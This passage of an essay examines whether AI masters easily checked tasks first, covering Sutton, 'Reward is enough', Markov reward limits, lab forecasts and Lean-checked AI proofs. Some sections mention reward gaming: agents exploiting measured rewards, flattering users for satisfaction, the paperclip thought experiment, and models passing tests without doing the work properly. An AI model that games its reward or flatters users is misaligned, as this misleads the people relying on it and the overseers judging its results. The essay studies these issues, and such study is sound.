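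The bitter lesson presupposes only a training objective, or an equivalent criterion for a search. The objective has to be quick enough to compute billions of times, and doing better on it has to improve performance on the task. Next-token prediction meets both conditions for translation, because people have published so many translations. Sutton's essay therefore doesn't support the idea that a task must be checkable before AI can learn it. Wei reads the same history as showing that people could optimise almost anything they could measure. Pretraining shows that models also improve at things developers never measured, if the text contains enough examples of them.

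People did need some check to discover that GPT-2 could translate. A few thousand test sentences were enough, whereas training on a check requires scoring every attempt.

### Sutton and Patel on goals

Sutton doubts that pretraining is the right kind of learning. He follows John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested in their September 2025 interview that a language model has a goal, predicting the next token, Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal because the prediction has no effect on the world. He also rejected imitation as a source of prior knowledge because, without ground truth, there is nothing to test that knowledge against.

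In the table's terms, Sutton is right that pretraining has an objective and no check. But his complaint also applies to some of his own examples. An image classifier learns what a person would say about a photograph, and it never acts and learns from the result. If learning from human labels doesn't count as learning from experience, then vision and most of speech recognition aren't evidence for the kind of AI he now wants. They still support his narrower lesson of 2019, that learning with a lot of computing beats rules written by hand.

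Patel answered that people who build on language models mostly agree with Sutton about the future. They too expect most computing to go into learning from experience, and think a model that has imitated people is the best place to start. He compared this to hunting seals in the Arctic, where no one could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without being poisoned, so young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small changes later. Sutton accepted this account of culture but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels.

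The main disagreement was about whether starting from imitation does harm. Sutton conceded that it needn't in principle, but said that in practice it always has, because researchers become attached to human knowledge and others overtake them with more scalable methods. He expects the same to happen to language models when human text runs out.

Sutton's public statements in 2026 are a little softer. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he called language models both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, since they use enormous computing power but depend on what people have written. He also said that an agent must be able to tell for itself that it is doing well, which is close to his Verification Principle of 2001. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from the same year,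 he said that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student and the co-founder of their company Oak Lab, accepted any amount of pretraining but objected that models stop learning once people start using them.

### Practice on top of imitation

The leading models of 2026 are built roughly as Patel described. They first imitate human text and then practise on tasks whose results can be checked, so in mathematics and programming they have something like the goal that Sutton found missing. A proof that Lean rejects is wrong, whatever people have written about the subject. Models of this kind have proved VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, which is strong evidence that starting with imitation doesn't have to hold a system back.

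Sutton can reply that mathematics is the easy case. In the Sequoia Capital interview he compared it with Go, where the rules determine exactly what each move does, just as Lean determines exactly what each step does to a proof. A system can therefore plan ahead without first learning how its world works. He thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn such a model of the world and then plan with it.

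He can also point to Go, where AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had started from human games. Language models could be overtaken in the same way. But AlphaProof, unlike AlphaGo Zero, needed human examples to start, and a system that learned mathematics entirely from its own attempts would need another way to get its first successes.

Sutton's criticism is much stronger for work that has no good check, where a model can rely only on imitation and generalisation. The model usually can't learn from the outcome either, because its parameters stay the same after release. Javed mentioned the coding company Cursor as an exception, since it updates its autocomplete model using data from many users. But he pointed out that one customer who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else whose data goes into the same update.

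## Is "reward is enough" the same claim?

Sutton's complaint that language models have no goal matters more if you accept a bolder idea he helped to put forward in 2021, that pursuing a single goal could produce the whole of intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...", meaning that they are a means to it. A reward here is a single number that measures, at each moment, an agent's progress towards its goal. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and everything outside it, including its own body, is the environment.

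The paper's main example is a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To stay fed, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It gets no direct reward for perception, planning, memory or social skill, but it needs all of them because nuts vary in size and shape, the weather changes, and rivals are nearby.

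The variety of abilities therefore comes from the world rather than the reward. Silver and colleagues expect that other rewards, such as avoiding pain or surviving longer, would produce much the same abilities. They suggest that an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and build a pebble-collecting corporation.

"Reward is enough" also conjectures that a powerful enough system that learns by trial and error in a complex environment would become generally intelligent in practice. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, attack and defence from a reward that was zero until the end of the game. The paper acknowledges that board games are far narrower than the world a squirrel lives in.

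### How a reward differs from a check

The verifiability claim is about which tasks AI will master early, whereas *Reward is enough* is about which abilities would appear in an agent that had become very good at maximising some reward. The two are easy to confuse because RLVR uses the result of a check as the reward, but Silver and colleagues assume that the environment supplies the reward at every step, however much computation that would take.

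"Reward is enough" gives a kitchen robot as its second example. The robot's reward is the cleanliness of the kitchen, and a footnote suggests that a person could judge this by occasional inspection. With one inspection a day, the robot would need about 14,500 years to collect as many scores as R1-Zero received in training. This is no objection to the paper's hypothesis, which doesn't depend on how hard the scores are to collect. But if the verifiability claim is right, cleaning kitchens would be a very hard task to train.

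Silver and colleagues say that an agent can't learn from a long stream of experience without feedback along the way. But they don't say how much feedback is enough, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Someone could accept their whole hypothesis and have no opinion on whether AI will master proofs before business strategy.

The hypothesis is more optimistic on one point than Karpathy, who thinks developers can only hope that skills carry over from checkable tasks to others. In the squirrel example, the animal acquires its memory without anyone checking it. If the hypothesis is right, AI can likewise acquire an ability that nobody knows how to check, as long as it needs that ability to reach some measurable goal.

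The two claims are most similar on imitation. Silver and colleagues argue that a large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, so an agent that learns only from such data will stay close to what the data contains. This is nearly the same as the necessity version of the verifiability claim, that without a check AI cannot get far beyond its human examples.

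### Can one number hold several goals?

Most of the critics attack an older idea of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. The three claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hypothesis | Any goal | Some reward expresses it |
| Reward is enough | A good reward-maximiser in a rich world | It develops the abilities of intelligence |
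| Verifiability claim | A task and a way to check its results | How soon AI masters the task |

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object that most real decisions involve several conflicting goals. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting rules out some reasonable compromises.

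Suppose a self-driving car can drive in three ways:

| | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Reckless | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the cautious style scores 10w, the reckless style scores 10(1 − w), and the balanced style scores 4 for any w. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the balanced style never scores highest, though most passengers would probably prefer it.

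This rules out weighted sums, but not single numbers in general. The lower of a trip's two scores is also a single number, and maximizing it would select the balanced style. A strict order of priorities is a harder case for Silver and colleagues. If even the smallest gain in safety must outweigh any gain in speed, and both can vary continuously, no single number can represent the preference, but a very large weight on safety would come close enough for most purposes.

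Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which operate on different timescales, and no known chemical or region of the brain combines them into one universal reward. Sutton had defended the single number shortly before, in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021). Asked about competing goals, he said that people are good at trading them off against each other. He sees money, a house and friendships as ways of getting one underlying reward, and the world forces us to choose between them. But he called the single number something like his "null hypothesis", which he would keep as long as he could because he loved its simplicity.

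Separate scores have a practical advantage even if one number would do. An agent that tracks safety and speed separately can adjust at once when its owner's priorities change, while one that has seen only the total has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues also find the pebble collector alarming. It closely resembles a thought experiment from AI safety in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources making them.

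### A task that a simple reward can't express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. This is the usual kind of reward, and it depends only on the agent's current situation and what it does there, not on what it did before. Two of the researchers, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, also wrote *Reward is enough* with Silver and Sutton.

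One of their examples has two situations and two possible actions. Picture a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. It must press one button on each visit, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, and either way round is fine. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in the second. The robot has four ways to behave:

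| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | r₁ + b₂ |
| blue | red | yes | b₁ + r₂ |
| red | red | no | r₁ + r₂ |
| blue | blue | no | b₁ + b₂ |

The totals for the two acceptable behaviours add up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable behaviours earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no choice of the four rewards expresses the task.

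Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small artificial worlds, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found some that no Markov reward could express. No Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" either, if the agent may choose any direction.

Two scores solve the button problem. One can count red presses and the other blue presses, and the robot has to get at least one of each per round. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) supports Vamplew and colleagues by proving that a set of Markov rewards can always pick out the acceptable behaviours if those behaviours involve no randomness.

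But memory solves it too. A reward that knows which button the robot pressed last can simply pay 1 for a change of colour. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward can do without memory. The goal must rank all possible outcomes consistently, including gambles between them, and the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues as h must have the form

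u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest counts after it. The first step may shrink the importance of what follows, but it can't change which continuation is better. In the two rooms it does exactly that, because blue is the right second press after red and the wrong one after blue.

How much a reward has to express also depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is one fixed way of behaving, with no randomness, some Markov reward always makes that behaviour the best. But a suitable Markov reward may not exist if it must also rank all the inferior behaviours correctly. They think the ranking matters because training in a complicated world rarely finds the best behaviour, so the reward has to steer training towards the better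 of two imperfect ones.

None of this refutes *Reward is enough*. Silver and colleagues' argument requires only that some reward produce intelligence, not that there be a reward for every goal. They also define the environment in a way that lets the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. Abel and colleagues left the newer hypothesis to later work.

The theorem also poses little problem for RLVR, since the check usually runs on a complete answer and can easily require the second half to differ from the first. Wentworth's fridge is a harder case because he couldn't say what a correct check would be, while Abel's theorem is about tasks that somebody has already defined exactly.

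### Could the hypothesis be wrong?

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as maximising reward. The essay compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton came close to conceding the point when he told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

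Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that you can find a reward to fit any behaviour, for example by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence, and that this would show nothing. They say their hypothesis is much stronger, because it predicts that language and other abilities will emerge from rewards that nobody designed to produce them. If an agent became excellent at collecting pebbles in a rich world but never learned to plan or remember, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

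A defender could still say that the world wasn't rich enough or the agent wasn't powerful enough, and Silver and colleagues don't say how to measure either. I think the hypothesis is testable in a loose sense, but nobody could say in advance which experiment would settle it.

The essay's other objection is that rewards only select among things an agent already does. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly or use sonar like a bat. People also gave AlphaZero the rules, the idea of taking turns and a search method, so reward was not enough even for Go. RLVR has the same limit, since a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can learn from more than its reward, such as by predicting what it will observe or by watching others. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the title sound stronger than the argument. Sutton told AIhub that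 reward is enough for stating the problem but not for solving it.

*Reward is not enough* (2022) makes the related complaint that the hypothesis largely repeats radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by rewards and punishments without appeal to the mind. Silver and colleagues had already replied that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use an internal state.

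### Rewards measured in the world

If reward is enough, the practical problem is where to get rewards for ordinary work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose using measurements that come from the environment after the agent has acted, which they call grounded rewards. A health assistant's reward might combine its user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be the student's exam results.

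They contrast this with what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a recipe or an exercise plan before anyone has tried it. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a plan that works better than the expert would expect, because the expert will mark it down. People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting a consequence, for example that a cake they ate was tasty.

An agent that pursued only one such signal would be a poor assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way for users to choose and combine them. A neural network takes in what the user says and what the sensors measure, and produces a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Learning then happens at two levels:

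1. The agent learns to act so as to increase the reward that the network currently gives.
2. The network's own parameters change so that pursuing this reward leaves the user more satisfied.

If the network gives too much weight to steps and the user says that the long walks are hurting their knees, the second level reduces that weight and the agent starts to suggest something else. A watch that records heart rate every minute produces about 526,000 readings a year, compared with 52 ratings from a user who gives one a week. Silver and Sutton hope this approach will get a lot of learning from a little human judgement, but they describe no experiment that tries it.

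The proposal would greatly widen what counts as checkable. Health advice has no answer key, but a watch can measure what happens after someone follows it. Silver and Sutton list dozens of measurable signals, including profit, crop yields, energy use and "likes".

It would also relax one of Karpathy's conditions, that the system can restart a task and try again. They want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years. Without restarts, the agent needs another way to compare its options, so they suggest a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action. The assistant could estimate how recommending a gym or a health podcast would affect the user's sleep, and correct its model when the real measurements arrive.

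### What measurement doesn't fix

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real consequences take time. A new drug still needs trials, for example, and they think such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. Noise makes the delays longer. Suppose a person's resting heart rate varies by about 5 beats a minute from day to day, and a piece of advice lowers it by 1. For that effect to be twice its standard error, you would need about 200 days with the advice and 200 without. Pooling data from thousands of users would help a lot, but their bodies would still take weeks to respond. Pooling isn't possible for global carbon dioxide levels, which Silver and Sutton suggest as a reward for a climate agent, because there is only one planet to measure.

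Measured rewards can also be gamed. Beta blockers, a common heart drug, lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, and a tutor can raise exam results by drilling old papers. Silver and Sutton's answer is the second level of learning, in which the network changes the reward if people show concern, so that an agent making paperclips would stop long before it had used up the Earth. They compare this to how people revise each other's targets when they notice someone gaming them, and they admit that it offers no guarantee.

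User feedback works only when the user notices the problem in time. A user may be delighted with advice that will harm them in twenty years, and an agent rewarded for user satisfaction has a reason to flatter. The system therefore still ultimately depends on human judgement, though people now judge results.

Silver and Sutton's evidence that the new era is beginning comes mostly from much easier cases. They cite AlphaProof, which used Lean to check its proofs, and DeepSeek's work on R1, where a program could compare answers with a key. Both examples support learning from experience when the check is nearly perfect, but they provide little evidence that it works with signals such as heart rate. Silver and Sutton note that earlier reinforcement learning mastered simulations with precisely defined rewards but never extended to open-ended problems in the real world.

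Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea. *Era of Experience*, a commentary from March 2026, reports that his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, was raising about $1 billion in its first funding round, a record for a European startup. The amount shows what investors expect, but not yet whether the method works.

Cursor already improves its autocomplete in a somewhat similar way, by updating it with data from its users. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, and a popular product collects many of these reactions. If the verifiability claim is right, grounded rewards should bring progress on tasks like this long before they produce a good health adviser.

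## What did the labs predict for coding and mathematics, and what happened?

Programming and mathematics already have the kind of quick feedback that Silver and Sutton hope to get from watches and exam results. In 2025 and early 2026, people at Anthropic forecast that AI would advance fastest in work like this, partly because it is easy to check.

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (22 May 2025), Patel asked two of the company's researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, why AI had improved so much more at software engineering than at everything else. Douglas said it was partly because software engineering is "very verifiable", whereas judging an essay takes taste.

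Douglas forecast that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work, "or a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work". He also expected AI to speed up Nobel Prize-winning research before it wrote Pulitzer-worthy novels, because people can verify more of the steps in research. Bricken was more hopeful about writing. He knew of at least two people who had used language models to write long books, though he didn't say whether the books were good.

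Douglas thought reinforcement learning with a clean score could take a language model past human experts, as it had taken programs in Go and chess. Patel raised the finding by Yue and colleagues that this training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Douglas replied that the models in that study had probably received far less computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

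Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar reason in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expected that in one or two years AI would manage "end-to-end coding", which covers the whole job, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.

His doubts were about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He still gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He split the other 10% about equally between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the possibility that AI falls short on the hard-to-verify tasks.

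Patel objected that someone who believed models generalise as people do wouldn't emphasise verification so much. Amodei answered that skills were already carrying over from checkable tasks to others, which was why he was almost sure. He compared this to the step from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. He expects practice on a wider range of tasks to improve generalisation in the same way. Amodei therefore thinks AI will master easily checked tasks sooner, but will probably master the rest too. Karpathy was less confident that skills would carry over like this.

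| Forecast | Due | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: agents do a junior engineer's day, or a couple of competent hours | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Partly, because a day and a couple of hours are very different standards |
| Douglas: Nobel-level research before Pulitzer-level novels | No date | Only after agreeing how much of the work AI must do |
| Amodei: end-to-end coding | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not yet |

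If Douglas's Nobel forecast only required AI to help with the research, it had already come true when he made it. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

### The jump that didn't come in early 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a more exact expectation, which he reported in August 2025 had been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, especially for easily checked programming tasks. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and these tasks suited it best.

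Greenblatt used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He had thought very fast progress might mean a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but no model was close to that. He had also thought models might get nearly the highest possible score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Progress sped up somewhat. The horizon's doubling time fell from a historical average of about 210 days to about 135 days in 2025, which raised its yearly growth from 3.3-fold to 6.5-fold. Greenblatt warned that the whole difference might come from a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model.

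This result is useful because there was no sudden leap even under favourable conditions. The tasks had automatic checks, and the companies had greatly increased training on such tasks. Evidently, knowing that a task has a good check isn't enough to predict how much a given increase in training will improve ability.

Greenblatt then became too cautious. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. So he may have had a sound reason to expect fast progress but mistimed it, although the later speed-up could have other causes, such as AI helping to build its successors.

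### Coding inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how well agents do the work its own researchers give them. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses that term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

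Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The published success rates therefore cover only work whose results could be determined, which is the work AI should do best according to the verifiability claim. If agents do worse on the rest, the rates are too high for their work as a whole. But researchers hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would lower the rates.

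OpenAI published the second report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that they do so without human help.

That is six months after Douglas's later deadline. His lower standard, a couple of hours of competent independent work, looks roughly met, since a research task at OpenAI is probably harder than a junior engineer's. His higher standard, a full day of such work, is more doubtful on these figures, because so many of the longer successes needed a person to step in.

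Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a model being trained and noticing problems. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model to produce answers.

Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain this gap. A computer can compare the output of new inference code with that of the old code and time them both. Checking whether a training run is healthy seems harder. The inference tasks may be more difficult, with more parts that have to work together, and OpenAI's engineers presumably give agents the difficult ones. If so, difficulty matters more than checkability here, even within programming.

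The September figures fit the claim better in one respect. High-level planning, such as deciding which research to pursue, is hard to check, and it made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced. But researchers may also prefer to do this planning themselves, so the share doesn't measure what agents could do.

### A proof of 17 million lines

In August 2025 the mathematician Aaron Pixton wrote that language models are most useful where you can easily verify their work (Pixton, 2025). He said that it is easy to run code on test cases but hard to check whether a mathematical statement is true.

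He was describing a mathematician reading a chatbot's argument. A computer can check the argument instead if someone writes all of it in the exact language of Lean, a proof-checking program. The largest demonstration of this so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes can differ from the estimate given by a smooth formula. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

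Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The check took about a day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof only eight days before, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers answered them:

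1. Is the formal statement the right one? It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

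The fourth question matters because a proof could exploit a bug in Lean. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Everyone ran these checks on a plain export of the proof, so that hidden code in the original files couldn't interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the work on his university's computers. He compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. He later confirmed a shorter version of the proof, with 76,000 lines.

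On the same day, as Torres describes, Ravi Vakil posted an ordinary 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. Those readers could point to steps that looked wrong, but no number of such readings could have given the assurance that Lean gave for Alpöge's proof in a day.

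The check doesn't explain the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and the 22 November draft is 265 pages long. The draft reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove outright.

A Lean check of a theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Torres summarises an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. When the two differ, the theorem is still as certain as the Lean proof makes it, but the written argument may be wrong.

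These checks took place after the proof existed, so they show that a good check lets people accept work they can't follow, but not how much practice on checked proofs helped Claude find it. Human guidance helped too. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge had worked with Claude repeatedly over months, with expert direction.

### Two problems in optimisation

Four days later OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming finds the best way to divide up limited resources. A bakery might use it to split its flour and oven time between bread and cakes.

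The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, called a polytope, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The standard method walks from corner to corner along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether getting from one corner to another ever takes more than n − d steps, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. For a cube, which has six sides and three dimensions, the limit is three steps, and opposite corners are three edges apart.

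In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope that breaks the limit by about 5%. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d limits the walk, and Huiberts recalls that experts disagreed. OpenAI's model showed that none does by constructing polytopes whose longest walks eventually outgrow any polynomial. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the proof passed Lean's check, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing it used or how much people guided the model.

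The other result is an algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps it takes has a polynomial limit that doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. A single answer is easy to check, because a linear program's solution can come with the kind of certificate that John Cook described. But showing that the algorithm is quick on every possible input takes a proof, because no number of quick answers would be enough.

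### Why so many counterexamples?

Before these results, on 12 August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding counterexamples, meaning objects that break a supposed rule. OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems a few days earlier.

Ease of checking might explain AI's success with counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that a proof has to cover every case, whereas a counterexample is a single object, so you can keep guessing until you find one. If each guess is easy to test, the search is like Sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to check.

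The explanation works well for the Jacobian conjecture, one of Gowers's four examples. The conjecture is about polynomial formulas such as (x, y) → (x + y², y), which the formulas (u, v) → (u − v², v) undo. It said that such an inverse always exists if the determinant of the original formulas' derivatives is a constant other than zero. To confirm a counterexample, you check that the determinant is such a constant and that two different inputs give the same output. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) agrees that this check was quick and that finding the formulas was the hard part.

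It works much less well for the other three:

| Problem | What AI found | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Formulas without a polynomial inverse | A short calculation |
| Unit distance conjecture | Arrangements of points with unexpectedly many pairs exactly one unit apart | A proof about ever larger arrangements |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | Unexpectedly large networks that avoid single-colour triangles | A proof about any number of colours |
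| Existence of a non-sofic group | A system of reversible operations that no shuffling of finitely many objects imitates closely | A proof that rules out every close imitation |

In the Ramsey problem, for example, one can colour every pair among 16 people with one of three colours so that no group of three has all its pairs in the same colour. A computer can confirm a proposed colouring by checking all 560 groups of three. But OpenAI's result is about how fast the maximum number of people grows as colours are added, and no finite list of colourings could establish that.

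So three of the four "counterexamples" needed proofs. Once written in Lean, those proofs are no easier to check than a proof that a conjecture is true. Ease of checking the final result therefore can't explain why the famous successes were mostly disproofs.

Gowers has a different explanation. He suggests that language models can draw on a huge amount of mathematics and keep trying after many failures, so they do well where the best method is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. Some ways of finding examples suit this, such as running through well-known objects or choosing one at random. Others suit it less because they depend on judging whether an approach is making progress, as when you make a guess, work out what went wrong and improve it. The unit distance result seems to fit his account, because it came from applying algebraic number theory to a problem that few specialists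 in that field had reason to work on.

He thought models still lacked a "nose" for promising directions. He often got replies from GPT-5.6 Pro saying that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These sounded encouraging at first, but not after five of them had led to no visible progress. Published proofs are little help in learning to recognize promising directions, because they leave out the approaches that failed.

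Checking does matter at this level, because the weakness Gowers describes is in the part of mathematics that has no good check. Lean can verify a finished proof but can't assess whether half an idea is worth another week. Gowers suggests penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends. Scoring finished attempts might also be enough, since AlphaGo Zero learned to evaluate unfinished positions using only the results of complete games.

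Gowers expected his observation to date quickly, and it did. OpenAI released 377 results in October, by Torres's count, most of them from a single prompt. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues some of these results, including further counterexamples but also many positive theorems. One theorem is that a program with very little memory gains nothing essential from being able to toss coins. Another gives a faster way to multiply matrices. Some of the results had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of these could have issues.

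The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and anyone would count it as a theorem. AlphaProof's old weakness in combinatorics also seems to have faded. The October catalogue lists 37 groups of combinatorics results, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes of major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. Lean was available throughout, so the ability to check proofs was not what changed between August and November.

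### Other reasons for the same success

AI has done about as well in coding and mathematics as Douglas and Amodei expected, but this is weak evidence for the reason they gave. AI was already better at these two fields than at others in May 2025, so anyone who extended the trend would have forecast the same.

Someone who thought checking was unimportant would too. Models can learn from the enormous amounts of code and mathematics that people have published. Software also earns AI companies a lot of money, which is the "labs care" half of Karpathy's explanation. The people who train the models write code all day, so they notice what goes wrong. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, mostly through coding agents.

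Someone undecided between checking and these other causes would start with 50% confidence in each explanation. If coding and mathematics had a 90% chance of staying ahead under the first explanation and an 85% chance under the second, seeing them stay ahead should raise that person's confidence in checking to only about 51%.

Comparisons within a single field are more informative, because data, money and attention vary less there. The evidence from them is mixed. METR's maintainers rejected many programs that had passed their tests, which suggests that models improve most at what the training check measures. But the failures on inference code were in checkable, valuable work that OpenAI's own staff do every day.

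Money doesn't as easily explain the companies' work on pure mathematics, since hardly anyone pays for proofs. The companies do get publicity from it, partly because Lean can check a proof before anyone has read it. Alpöge released a proof that nobody had read, and a day later the experts best placed to doubt it had declared it correct. A company has much less reason to spend months on a problem if people will argue for years about whether it succeeded. Mathematics therefore probably got some of its attention because it is easy to check, and treating attention as a rival explanation understates what checking contributed.

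## Which versions of the claim hold up?

AI's success in coding and mathematics fits several different claims about checking, and some of them could be false even if others are true. The verifiability claim has at least four versions:

| Version | What it claims | Who asserts it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check | Wei, in the second sentence of his law | A solvable, easily checked task that AI keeps failing despite serious effort |
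| Proportionality | The easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI on it | Wei, in the first sentence | Tasks with equally good checks that need very different amounts of training |
| Ordering | If two tasks are otherwise alike, AI masters the more checkable one first | Karpathy in November 2025, and Wei when he predicts a "jagged edge" | AI mastering hard-to-check tasks as early as similar checkable ones |
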